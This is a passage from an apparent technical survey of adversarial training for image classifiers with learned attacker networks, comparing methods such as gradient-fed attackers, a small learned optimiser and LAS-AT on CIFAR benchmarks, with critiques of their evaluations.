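The gains of 2.85 and 6.12 points over ordinary training aren't noise, since the standard deviations are between about 0.3 and 0.7 points. Random perturbations did almost nothing, so the gains depend on how the perturbations are chosen. But the classifier was deliberately small, to leave room for improvement, and had no weight decay or batch normalisation. Joint training with a different attacker did little for Wang and Yu's larger networks, taking their clean accuracy from 91.59% to 91.08% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.11% to 70.99% on CIFAR-100.

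The evidence on robustness is much weaker. Lee and colleagues attacked the trained classifiers with a one-step gradient attack, computed either on the classifier under attack or on a separate ordinary network. Their classifier withstood it better than one trained on FGSM examples. They used no multi-step attack, and the paper by Mądry and colleagues that made PGD the standard test appeared a month later. *SORA* (2026) warns that training against one-step attacks is prone to "catastrophic overfitting", in which a classifier keeps its accuracy under the one-step attack but loses it under stronger ones. Training with a learned attacker might avoid this problem, but a one-step test can't show whether it does.

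The method was also slow, taking three to four times as long as FGSM training.

Hyeungill Lee (2020), the first author of that paper, developed the idea in a doctoral thesis, *Generative Adversarial Trainer Defense to Adversarial Perturbations with GAN*. Lee calls the attacker a perturbation generator network and trains it to maximise the classifier's loss, so the two networks now play a minimax game. Lee uses a learned attacker because a classifier trained against a fixed attack becomes robust mainly to that attack, while a generator keeps adapting its perturbations to the current classifier.

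Lee reports a proof that this game is equivalent to minimising the adversarial loss. The inequality in the previous section limits how far this result applies to a real attacker network, because the game's loss equals the worst-case loss only if the amortisation gap is zero. Lee also reports that the method beats conventional adversarial training on several datasets, but the thesis uses its own evaluation method to measure robustness, which makes the result harder to compare with PGD figures from other work. In the second half of the thesis, Lee applies the same training to a network that predicts users' film ratings and finds that it makes the predictions more robust to adversarial noise.

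### Attackers that start from noise

Random input did not help an attacker against a fixed classifier. The variety it adds could help when the classifier is also learning, because a classifier that sees only one pattern at a time may learn to cancel that pattern and little else.

In Baytaş and Deb's method, Robustness-via-Synthesis, the attacker draws 640 random numbers and decodes them into a perturbation without using the image, its label or any input gradient. In each round, the attacker takes one training step and generates the perturbations again with its updated weights, and the classifier trains on those.

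They also changed what the players compete over. The classifier turns each image into an internal representation, also 640 numbers long, before it computes the class scores. For each batch, Baytaş and Deb compare the representations of the clean images with those of the altered ones using the optimal transport distance. This is the lowest total cost of matching one set to the other, where the cost of a match is the squared distance between the two representations. The attacker raises this distance $D$, and the classifier lowers

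$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) + D$$

so the attacker no longer aims at mistakes as such. It tries to move the representations as far as possible, and it can do this without labels. The matching may also pair an altered image with a different clean image, so $D$ describes the batch as a whole.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the classifier kept nearly all of its clean accuracy, which was 94.42% under ordinary training. Its robustness depends heavily on the test:

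| Attack | Trained with the noise-fed attacker | Trained with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17% | 87.25% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 65.24% | 47.33% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.50% | 45.91% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62% | 45.29% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps | 27.54% | 46.54% |
| AdvGAN, trained on this classifier | 72.44% | 84.98% |

The noise-fed method leads the PGD-trained classifier by 18 points at ten attack steps, but by only three at a hundred. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient attack with a different loss, it trails by 19. The PGD-trained classifier's accuracy hardly changes across gradient attacks, so the noise-fed method's ten-step figure mostly reflects an attack that stopped too early. Even 27.54% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

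Results from transfer attacks support the same conclusion. PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary network hardly affected Mądry's classifier, but they lowered this classifier's accuracy from 94.17% to about 71%, so it evidently still shares many weaknesses with undefended networks.

The results on other datasets are better. Under the 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack, the method's accuracy was 38.25% on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.87% for PGD training. On photographs of house numbers, it was 46.33%, compared with 41.60% for PGD training. Baytaş and Deb don't explain why the results on CIFAR-10 are so much worse.

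It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from the attacker. When Baytaş and Deb removed $D$ from the classifier's loss, accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.50% to 24.55%. When they kept $D$ there but trained the attacker to raise the ordinary classification loss, accuracy fell only to 52.01%. On this dataset, the extra term in the classifier's loss mattered far more than the attacker's goal. On the house numbers, accuracy fell from 60.53% to 6.66% with the first change and to 29.29% with the second. They report no comparison with plain random noise in place of the trained attacker, which would settle the question.

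The attacker's perturbations stayed varied during training. Baytaş and Deb generated 100 perturbations for each test image at many points during training. As the classifier improved, the altered images' representations moved closer to those of the originals, but their spread remained about the same. So the poor Carlini–Wagner result on CIFAR-10 wasn't caused by the attacker collapsing to a single pattern.

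In *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gave their attacker random noise along with the image and its gradient, applied the attacker repeatedly to strengthen the perturbation, and added a loss term that rewards variety. In the comparison by Baytaş and Deb, the resulting CIFAR-10 classifier has lower clean accuracy, 78.91%, but its robust accuracy drops much less as the number of PGD steps grows, from 39.69% under ten steps to 38.39% under a hundred.

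*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) makes the attacker's randomness explicit. The attacker receives an input and its label and outputs a mean perturbation and a standard deviation, which define a bell-shaped distribution of attacks. The attacker trains in the style of a GAN, and the main model then trains on samples from this distribution. The framework also covers regression, where the model predicts a number and the attacker tries to make that prediction less accurate.

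### How much the attacker's design matters

Wang and Yu trained a separate CIFAR-10 classifier with each of the four attackers from the previous section. Against a fixed, undefended classifier these had differed enormously in strength. One would expect the stronger attackers to produce more robust classifiers, but they didn't:

| Attacker used in training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
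|---|---|---|---|
| Image, narrow network | 88.70% | 67.28% | 33.56% |
| Image, wide network | 89.10% | 67.05% | 33.38% |
| Noise only | 89.73% | 69.43% | 35.16% |
| Label only | 88.72% | 67.09% | 37.70% |

The classifier trained against the label-fed attacker had the highest accuracy under PGD, even though that attacker can generate only ten patterns at any given point in training. Wang and Yu call the similarity slightly surprising and suggest that it arises from the four networks having nearly the same output layers. Another possible reason is that the patterns keep changing during joint training, so the classifier is trained on many more than ten over 200,000 rounds. Measuring the attacker against a frozen classifier doesn't capture this change.

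Wang and Yu conclude that the attacker's architecture has little effect on the result, and that step sizes and the number of steps each network takes seem to matter more. This is an impression from their experiments, and they don't report a systematic test of different schedules. Their main experiment gives it some indirect support. There, a classifier trained with the same wide image-fed design reached 44.28% under the same PGD attack, compared with 33.38% in the table. That gap of almost 11 points is more than twice the spread between all four designs in the table. Wang and Yu don't explain it, and it could come from the training settings or from chance. With only one run per design, the differences in the table are too small to rank the attackers.

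*The Power of Many* (2025) saves computation by training the attacker first and the classifier afterwards. The attacker trains against a classifier that gets new random weights at the start of every epoch (one pass through the training data) and keeps them until the next, so it has to learn patterns that disturb many classifiers. The attacker is then frozen and used to alter images in the training of any later classifier, with no further attacker steps. If classifiers benefit from the attacker's patterns changing during training, freezing the attacker should lose some of that benefit.

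A classifier trained later can adapt to this attacker, but the attacker can't adapt in return. Wang and Yu tested a cruder version of this setup, training a classifier on perturbations computed in advance on an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, the classifier did well against several transfer attacks, but white-box PGD reduced its accuracy to 11.35%.

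## Attackers that read the classifier's gradients

A frozen attacker can still adapt to a changing classifier if its input includes fresh information about that classifier. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is the obvious candidate, since FGSM and PGD already rely on it, and the attacker in the Generative Adversarial Trainer received a similar one. With $u = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for this gradient, the two kinds of attacker are

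$$\delta = g_\phi(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta = g_\phi(x, u)$$

The first formula omits the classifier's weights $\theta$, so an image-only attacker can exploit a weakness only if earlier training steps have stored information about it in $\phi$. Each classifier update makes some of that information outdated. The second formula includes $\theta$ through $u$, so the attacker's weights only need to encode a rule for turning gradients into perturbations, and that rule can still work after the classifier changes. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the published version of their 2020 paper, therefore describes the attacker as a learned optimiser.

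### FGSM as a special case

The smallest attacker of this kind has a single adjustable number $c$ and outputs $\epsilon \tanh(c\,u)$. For the toy detector with weights $(2, -1)$ and the input $(0.6, 0.2)$ with label +1, the gradient is $u = (-0.538, 0.269)$. With a budget of 0.4, the attacker does the following:

| Attacker | Perturbation | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | (−0.197, 0.105) | 0.50 |
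| $c = 5$ | (−0.396, 0.349) | −0.14 |
| $c = 20$ | (−0.400, 0.400) | −0.20 |
| FGSM | (−0.4, 0.4) | −0.20 |

As $c$ grows, the tanh approaches the sign function and the attacker approaches FGSM. A full-size attacker network can also match FGSM if it is large enough. Its layers only need to multiply the gradient by a very large number, so that the final tanh layer outputs $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u)$, although training may not find that setting.

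Suppose training now changes the detector's weights to $(2, 0.5)$. The worst perturbation becomes $(-0.4, -0.4)$, which lowers the score by 1.0. An image-only attacker that had settled on $(-0.4, 0.4)$ would lower it by only 0.6 until further training corrected its output. The gradient-fed attacker with $c = 20$ immediately outputs $(-0.400, -0.389)$ and lowers the score by 0.99.

The gradient also gives the attacker information about the label, because the loss depends on the label. In the earlier example of two inputs with opposite labels, the gradient changes sign with the label, so an attacker that receives it would have almost no amortisation gap.

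However, a gradient describes the loss only near the point where it is computed. In a deep network, the best perturbation also depends on how the gradient changes further away. The attacker can either learn how the gradient typically changes, which requires storing information about the classifier, or compute a second gradient at a more distant point.

### One gradient or two

Jiang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against three attackers, each a convolutional network ending in a scaled tanh layer. The first received only the image. The second received the image stacked with its gradient. The third applied the second design twice with the same weights, which makes it a recurrent network. It made a first perturbation $\delta^{(0)}$, computed a new gradient at $x + \delta^{(0)}$, fed both back into the network, and added the result to $\delta^{(0)}$, clipping the sum to the budget.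 These two steps imitate two steps of PGD. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two because training has to send gradients back through the whole chain, which takes more computation as steps are added.

With the second attacker, an update takes three forward passes:

1. The unaltered image goes through the classifier, and a backward pass gives the gradient $u$.
2. The image and $u$ go through the attacker, which outputs the perturbation.
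3. The altered image goes through the classifier. The resulting loss trains both networks, the classifier to lower it and the attacker to raise it.

This replaces the ten gradient computations of ten-step PGD with one, plus the cost of running and training the attacker.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.22% | 0.00% | – | 107 |
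| Attacker: image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | 294 |
| Attacker: image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 |
| Attacker: two recurrent steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 |
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | 1,311 |

Training against the image-only attacker produced no robustness. The classifier kept nearly all of its clean accuracy, which suggests that the attacker's perturbations were never very hard to classify. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of interaction between this attacker and the classifier, and they also found the attacker's training severely unstable. But Wang and Yu's image-only attackers, trained with five steps per batch and a gradient-norm penalty, did produce some robustness to PGD, so the missing gradient can't be the whole explanation. An image-only attacker seems to need much more help during training to stay effective against the classifier.

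The comparison with PGD training on CIFAR-10 is less exact than it appears in the table. Jiang and colleagues took the accuracies in the last row from Mądry's group without retraining the classifier. The original paper gives a slightly lower figure for PGD. That classifier trained against seven PGD steps, while the time of 1,311 seconds is for ten. Based on the number of passes, seven steps would take about 950 seconds, so the two-step attacker would save roughly 15% of the time and the one-step attacker about a third.

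CIFAR-100 is a better test because the PGD baseline was trained in the same study, with the same optimiser settings for the classifier. Under 100-step PGD, the baseline's accuracy was 22.06%, compared with 26.69% for the classifier trained against the one-step attacker and 29.75% for the one trained against the two-step attacker. The three classifiers ranked in the same order under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 62.68% for the baseline to 62.18% with the one-step attacker and 60.95% with the two-step attacker.

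The design of the attacker turned out to matter a good deal. A "slim" version shrinks the image partway through the network and cuts the epoch time for the gradient-fed attacker from about 620 to 480 seconds. Its training was unstable until Jiang and colleagues added a connection that carries the original input directly to the last layer. Even then, the results were uneven:

| Attacker used in training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
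|---|---|---|---|
| One step, full | 85.84% | 51.17% | 53.5% |
| One step, slim | 85.31% | 53.02% | 42.72% |
| Two steps, full | 85.35% | 54.32% | 57.07% |
| Two steps, slim | 75.36% | 46.12% | 40.82% |

The advantage of a second gradient depends on the attacker network that uses it. With the slim network, the second step worsens every measure, including clean accuracy, which falls by ten points. The slim one-step attacker might seem better than the full one on 20-step PGD alone, but its classifier is 11 points weaker under Carlini–Wagner.

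Jiang and colleagues also added an attacker that reads the classifier's gradients to adversarial interpolation training, which alters each image using the internal features of a second, randomly chosen image and also softens the label. Accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 67.84% to 79.20%, and clean accuracy rose by about one point. The robust figure is doubtful, because the best CIFAR-10 model on the 2026 RobustBench leaderboard reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, after years of further work. The attacks in this experiment most likely missed many harmful perturbations.

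*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the results using the original paper's training settings, without access to its code. The experimenters then trained the method with their own settings, and it did worse in most tests than their alternative, in which the attacker learns a distribution of perturbations for each image. The settings were chosen for that alternative, so the comparison may have favored it. Still, the 51% and 54% figures need support from more than one group's experiments.

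### Repeated steps and random noise

The attackers above output only one perturbation for a given image and classifier, so the classifier can learn to resist that one while others remain harmful. *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* uses repeated steps and random noise to try to prevent this. Jang and colleagues aimed for varied as well as strong perturbations, to expose the classifier's weaknesses as fully as possible.

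The recursion works like PGD, except that a network chooses the direction of each step. In Jang and colleagues' published training commands, the attacker takes ten steps, each up to a quarter of the budget. These steps can move a pixel across its whole allowed range, so later steps can correct an early one that went the wrong way. Each run also receives eight random numbers, so different draws can produce different perturbations of the same image.

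The loss alone would train the attacker to ignore the random numbers and produce its best perturbation every time. The extra reward for variety discourages this. Its setting in the code carries the name of the diversity-sensitive GAN, an earlier method whose reward compares the outputs for two random draws $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$\frac{\|\delta(x, z_1) - \delta(x, z_2)\|}{\|z_1 - z_2\|}$$

The ratio is high when a small change in the random numbers causes a large change in the perturbation. A weight sets how much the ratio counts relative to the classifier's loss. Jang and colleagues used 0.02 for handwritten digits, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for a larger photograph collection, so the right amount of variety evidently depends on the task. Too large a weight would reward perturbations that differ from each other but do little harm.

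They report better robustness than earlier methods on digits and CIFAR-10. They add on their code page that they used test performance to decide when to stop training. The test images therefore helped select the model, which makes the reported accuracies somewhat too high.

A later paper, *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (Xiong and Hsieh, 2020), reported less favourable results from running this code with its recommended settings on other CIFAR-10 classifiers. With VGG-16, an older convolutional design, the lowest accuracy across several attacks was 34.27%, compared with 40.75% for ordinary PGD training. With a wide residual network, it was 44.19%, compared with 45.13%. An epoch took 1,972 seconds, about sixteen times as long as with PGD training. The extra time did not improve accuracy in these tests, although settings tuned for one classifier may not suit another, and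 Xiong and Hsieh were promoting a method of their own.

### An optimiser with 120 weights

Xiong and Hsieh argue that a convolutional network as large as Jang and colleagues' generator, which has 500,944 weights, complicates joint training and doesn't capture how an attack should develop over many steps. Jiang and colleagues suspected instead that having more weights than necessary makes the attacker easier to train.

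Xiong and Hsieh motivated their learned optimiser with a small experiment on PGD. They replaced its constant step size with a line search, which tries a large step first and halves it until the loss rises enough. On handwritten digits, classifiers trained with the line search reached 88.71% accuracy under ordinary PGD, compared with 87.33% for those trained with fixed steps. When the attack at test time also used the line search, the accuracies were 88.00% and 86.09%. A better search for perturbations during training can therefore make a classifier more robust, but the line search needs many extra evaluations of the loss, so Xiong and Hsieh wanted a network that would choose good steps without them.

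Their optimiser treats every pixel value separately. For each one, it keeps a hidden state $h$, a short memory of ten numbers that starts at zero. At step $t$ it receives the gradient $g_t$ for that pixel value, updates the memory, and outputs a move $\delta_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(U g_t + W h_t), \qquad \delta_t = \tanh(V h_{t+1})$$

(The paper prints $h_t$ in the second equation, probably by mistake, since the first move would then always be zero.) The new pixel value is the old one plus $\delta_t$, clipped to the budget. $U$ and $V$ have ten weights each and $W$ has a hundred, for a total of 120. All 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image share these weights, but each has its own hidden state, so two values with the same current gradient can move differently if their earlier gradients differed.

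PGD is nearly a special case of this too. With $W = 0$ and very large positive values in $U$, the hidden state becomes ten copies of the gradient's sign, and a suitable $V$ turns these into a step of any chosen size below 1. A non-zero $W$ lets earlier gradients affect later moves. The optimiser can then keep moving in a direction shared by several gradients, or take smaller steps when the sign keeps flipping.

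This attacker can learn only an update rule, not a picture. Its 120 weights are shared by every pixel and are too few to store an image, and it has no access to the image, to neighbouring pixels, or even to the position of the pixel it is changing. Baluja and Fischer's attackers, by contrast, could store part of a faint ball in their weights.

Recurrent networks usually add a constant, called a bias, inside each tanh. Xiong and Hsieh removed the bias from both equations. Near a maximum of the loss, the gradient is close to zero and the pixel should stay where it is, but a bias would keep moving it. If the bias in the second equation were 0.01 and the hidden state were zero, every pixel value would rise by about 0.01 at each step, and the whole image would brighten by the full CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031 within four steps. Training could in principle push the bias to zero, but Xiong and Hsieh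 think this is unlikely when each attack lasts only ten steps.

To train the optimiser, they add up the classifier's loss after every step, giving later steps more weight:

$$\max_\phi \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} t \; L\big(\theta, x_t(\phi), y\big), \qquad T = 10$$

Here $x_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps. The classifier trains only on the last of these images, but in the paper's experiments, counting the losses from earlier steps as well worked better because it rewards an optimiser that raises the loss quickly. The tenth step gets ten times the weight of the first. Ten steps are also few enough to avoid a common problem with learned optimisers, in which gradients grow too large as they are propagated back through many steps.

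The classifier and the optimiser then take turns, as in the other methods. Xiong and Hsieh tried this both with the standard loss and with TRADES, in which the attacker tries to make the classifier's output on the altered image differ from its output on the original. They trained each classifier five times, kept the worst run, and tested it with five attacks, two of them learned. The table gives the lowest of the five accuracies:

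| Dataset and classifier | Loss | PGD training | Learned optimiser | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small network | Standard | 94.28% | 95.51% | 1.23 |
| Digits, small network | TRADES | 95.50% | 95.80% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Standard | 40.75% | 42.89% | 2.14 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | TRADES | 45.95% | 47.23% | 1.28 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | Standard | 45.13% | 45.98% | 0.85 |
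| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | TRADES | 52.68% | 54.11% | 1.43 |

Robust accuracy rose in every comparison, mostly by one to two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. In the last row, clean accuracy fell from 85.89% to 84.21%, more than robust accuracy rose, but with VGG-16 and TRADES, clean accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

Training time is a bigger objection. With the learned attacker, an epoch took 268.5 seconds instead of 122.2 under the standard loss, and 443.5 instead of 189.4 under TRADES. Xiong and Hsieh gave every method ten steps and call this a fair comparison, which it is per step. But in the same time, PGD training could have taken more than twenty steps per batch, or used some of the time for the line search that had already gained 1.4 points on digits. Without a comparison at equal time, it isn't clear that learning the rule was the best use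 of the extra computation.

The result weakens the idea that an attacker needs to be large. An attacker with 120 weights, given an undamaged gradient for every pixel, did better than a generator with over 4,000 times as many weights. Jiang and colleagues' slim attackers had trouble when the network shrank its input and became more stable when a direct connection restored the full gradient. Both findings fit the view that gradient quality matters more than size. But a small recurrent optimiser can also be hard to train. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021), which trains a similar recurrent network to attack already trained classifiers, warns of instability and refines the network's output with prior knowledge about good update directions.

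### The classifier's weights appear twice

Feeding gradients to the attacker has a catch. The classifier's update is exact with an image-only attacker, but with a gradient-fed one the loss is

$$L\big(\theta,\; x + g_\phi(x, u),\; y\big), \qquad u = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

and $\theta$ appears in it twice. A change in the classifier's weights affects how the classifier responds to the altered image $x'$, and it also changes the gradient that the attacker receives, which changes $x'$. The full derivative has a term for each:

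$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x', y) \;+\; \left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial u}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)$$

Since $u$ is already a derivative, $\partial u / \partial \theta$ consists of second derivatives. Software can compute the product without forming this huge matrix by sending gradients back through the earlier backward pass. This typically takes as long as a few extra passes for each gradient the attacker used, and all the intermediate values must stay in memory.

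For FGSM and PGD, the second term is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in $\theta$ doesn't change the signs. For a network with a smooth output, the term can be nonzero, so one must either include it or treat $u$ as a constant. Treating $u$ as a constant takes less computation but gives the wrong gradient for the loss above. Danskin's theorem justifies this only if the attacker has found the worst perturbation.

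The exact gradient has its own drawback, which is that it can shrink when the detector becomes more confident. Multiplying the toy detector's weights by four, from $(2, -1)$ to $(8, -4)$, doesn't change its answer on any input, but it makes the detector much more confident about the unaltered input, so the gradient there shrinks to $(-0.144, 0.072)$. For the attacker with $c = 5$ and a budget of 0.4, the perturbation then shrinks from $(-0.396, 0.349)$ to $(-0.247, 0.138)$, and the score under attack rises from −0.14 to 1.47. The attacker now fails to fool the detector, even though the original perturbation would still work.

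This is gradient masking, in which the classifier looks robust because its gradients mislead the attack, although harmful perturbations still exist. The second term of the derivative directly rewards such changes. FGSM would still have worked here because it uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. Further training could also correct the learned attacker by raising $c$. Leaving out the second term removes the direct reward but doesn't rule out masking, since training can still move the classifier towards weights on which the current attacker does badly.

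Jiang and colleagues looked for signs of gradient masking in their classifiers. PGD grew stronger with more steps and a larger budget, transfer attacks did less damage than white-box attacks, and random perturbations did little damage. These results are reassuring, although every white-box attack they used relied on gradients.

The exact update for the attacker's parameters $\phi$ also includes second derivatives, but only if the attacker uses more than one gradient. The first gradient is taken at the unaltered image, which doesn't depend on $\phi$, while the second is taken at a point the attacker has chosen, which does.

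The algorithm that Xiong and Hsieh print doesn't specify whether training the optimiser includes second derivatives, but timings give a partial answer. Ten-step PGD training takes eleven forward and backward passes per batch, and their method needs about ten more to train the optimiser on the loss after each step. Those extra passes alone would make training take 1.9 times as long. The measured ratio was 2.20, which leaves little time for computing second derivatives, so they probably treated the gradients as constants, a common shortcut in work on learned optimisers.

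Jiang and colleagues' objective contains $\theta$ in both places, and their timings are harder to interpret. Adding the gradient to the attacker's input lengthened the epoch by 324 seconds, about three times an ordinary training epoch and more than a single extra gradient should add, which would fit the exact derivative. But the second recurrent step, which requires another gradient and another run of the attacker, added only 188 seconds more. The published training commands for the generator of Jang and colleagues don't settle the question.

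### Newer searches for the worst case

Recent papers address separate parts of this approach, and not all of them use a network. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) revisits PGD's fixed step size, which wastes computation when it is too small and can make the search diverge when it is too large. The paper again uses a hand-written rule, which estimates how quickly the slope is changing and sets the step accordingly. A line search like the one Xiong and Hsieh tested then shortens any step that doesn't raise the loss enough. In the earlier work, the line search took a lot of computation because it needed many attempts, and a good first guess should reduce that number.

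*L2O-CCG* (2026) applies a learned optimiser to operations research, for plans that must hold up in the worst of many possible scenarios and where some decisions can wait until the scenario is known. A trained network searches step by step for the most costly scenario. As in Xiong and Hsieh's method, training backpropagates through a fixed number of search steps and needs no examples with known solutions. After training, the optimiser starts from several random points and keeps the best result, which reduces the effect of a failed search from any one of them.

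Training can also spread the search over many batches without an attacker network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which uses an adversarial loss to analyse a language model's weights, keeps one set of adversarial values throughout training, much as a learned attacker keeps its weights, and improves it by three gradient steps on each batch. According to the paper, the model in training might trap this long-lived adversary at a poor solution, where its loss would no longer mean much. For evaluation, the paper therefore starts with new adversarial values on every batch and uses more steps.

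## Networks that set a gradient attack's parameters, and generators trained to help the classifier

Xiong and Hsieh replaced PGD's update rule with a learned one. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps PGD and trains a "strategy network" only to choose the budget, step size and number of steps for each image. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same settings for every image, typically a budget of 8 pixel levels, a step size of 2 and 10 steps.

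The strategy network is a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, but it outputs probabilities over attack settings instead of classes. The budget ranges from 3 to 15, the step size from 1 to 6, and the number of steps from 3 to 15, all in whole numbers, which gives 1,014 combinations. For each training image, the method samples one combination from these probabilities, runs PGD with it against the current classifier, and trains the classifier on the result. Because PGD still computes the gradients, even poorly chosen settings give a perturbation fitted to the current classifier.

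### Learning from a score instead of a gradient

The attackers in earlier sections learned from a gradient that passed back through the perturbation into their weights. That method fails here because PGD takes a whole number of steps, so the loss has no gradient with respect to that number. Jia and colleagues instead use REINFORCE, an estimator from 1992 that needs only a score, called the reward, for each combination of attack parameters tried. Researchers train some text attackers the same way, because word choice is also discrete.

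Let $p_\phi(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the network gives to combination $a$ for image $x$, and let $R(a)$ be the reward. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\phi \sum_a p_\phi(a \mid x)\, R(a) \;=\; \sum_a p_\phi(a \mid x)\, R(a)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(a \mid x)$$

because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The right-hand side is an average over combinations drawn from the network itself, so one draw gives an estimate, $R(a)\,\nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(a \mid x)$, that is correct on average. Computing it requires only the gradient of the network's own output, not a gradient through PGD.

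The estimate is noisy, as the toy detector with weights $(2, -1)$ shows. Suppose the strategy network is a single number $s$, which picks a budget of 0.4 with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and a budget of 0.3 otherwise. The reward is the detector's loss, 0.80 for the larger budget and 0.64 for the smaller. At $s = 0$ both are equally likely. Drawing 0.4 gives an estimate of $0.80 \times 0.5 = 0.40$, and drawing 0.3 gives $0.64 \times (-0.5) = -0.32$. Their average, 0.04, is the correct gradient, but the estimates are ten and eight times that size, and the second has the wrong sign. A standard remedy is to subtract the average reward, here 0.72, from each reward, which makes both estimates exactly 0.04. The update that Jia and colleagues publish omits this correction and relies on averaging over the batch.

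### Three rewards that can disagree

A strategy network rewarded only for damage would play the same game as the attackers before it. Jia and colleagues add two rewards that depend on what the classifier learns from the attacked image $x_a$. They first make a trial update of the classifier on that image,

$$\hat\theta = \theta - \lambda\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_a, y)$$

and then compute

$$R(a) = L(\theta, x_a, y) \;-\; 2\,L(\hat\theta, \hat x, y) \;-\; 4\,L(\hat\theta, x, y)$$

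The first term rewards attack settings that raise the current classifier's loss. In the second, $\hat x$ is the same image after an ordinary ten-step PGD attack on the updated classifier, so this term rewards settings if training on their output leaves the classifier robust. The third rewards a low loss on the unaltered image after the update. The classifier trains only to lower the first term.

The toy detector shows how much the three can differ. It makes one trial update, with a learning rate of 1, on the input $(0.6, 0.2)$ under its worst perturbation for a given training budget. The table gives the updated detector's score on the clean input and under the worst perturbation of size 0.3.

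| Training budget | Loss on the attacked input | Score under attack after the update | Clean score after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 3.53 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 2.0 | 5.01 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

The largest budget does the most damage, but training with a budget of 0.9 gives the most robustness afterwards, and the smallest budget gives the highest clean accuracy. The best training budget for robustness is larger than the test budget, but beyond a certain point, training on more damaging attacks improves the detector's robustness less.

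### What the strategy network gained

Jia and colleagues added the strategy network to three training methods: standard PGD training with early stopping, TRADES, and AWP, which perturbs the classifier's weights as well as its inputs. The classifier was a wide residual network, and all tests used a budget of 8 pixel levels.

| Dataset and method | Clean, fixed settings | Clean, learned settings | AutoAttack, fixed | AutoAttack, learned |
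|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 85.17% | 86.23% | 51.69% | 53.58% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.72% | 85.24% | 53.40% | 54.15% |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 85.57% | 87.74% | 53.90% | 55.52% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 60.89% | 61.80% | 27.86% | 29.03% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 58.61% | 60.62% | 25.94% | 28.12% |
| CIFAR-100, AWP | 60.38% | 64.89% | 28.86% | 30.77% |

Robust accuracy rose in every row and clean accuracy in all but one, which is unusual because the two normally trade off. The results are also more trustworthy than most in this field because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. With a much larger CIFAR-10 network, though, the gain was only 0.41 points over the best result then published without extra data.

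Early in training the network used every budget from 3 to 15, but by the end a few large values dominated. Jia and colleagues read this as a natural curriculum, in which a more robust classifier needs stronger attacks. Alternatively, the network may have needed time to learn that the damage reward favours large budgets at every stage, since a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Jia and colleagues report that random search and two automatic search methods over the same ranges gave less robust classifiers, which counts against this alternative. But their tables don't include the obvious check, a PGD baseline with a fixed large budget such as 12.

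Another of their results raises doubts about how much the learning matters. Each strategy update needs a second PGD attack, on the trial classifier, so updating the strategy network on every batch increased the training time of a smaller classifier from 261 minutes with plain PGD training to 1,378. Updating it once every 40 batches took 365 minutes and did not reduce accuracy, at least in these single runs. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 54.29%, compared with 53.71% when updating it on every batch and 53.15% for plain PGD training. Even the less frequent updates make training 40% longer than plain PGD training, and *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) describes the method as computationally intensive.

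### An automated attacker trained by gradient

*A2* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) chooses an attack's settings with less computation. Its attacker keeps the budget fixed and chooses a method and a step size at each of ten steps. The seven methods are the gradient's sign, the raw gradient, each of these with momentum, two kinds of random noise, and no change, which lets an attack end early. Ten steps with seven methods give about 282 million sequences, one of which is ordinary PGD.

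To make the choices, the attacker multiplies the current gradient by a learned matrix, which turns it into a short vector. It compares this vector with a learned vector for each option, and the closer the match, the higher the option's score. For the step size, the attacker takes a weighted average of five sizes, which already varies smoothly with the scores. The method has to be a single pick, so Xu and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax trick:

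$$\gamma = \mathrm{softmax}\big((e + \kappa)/\tau\big)$$

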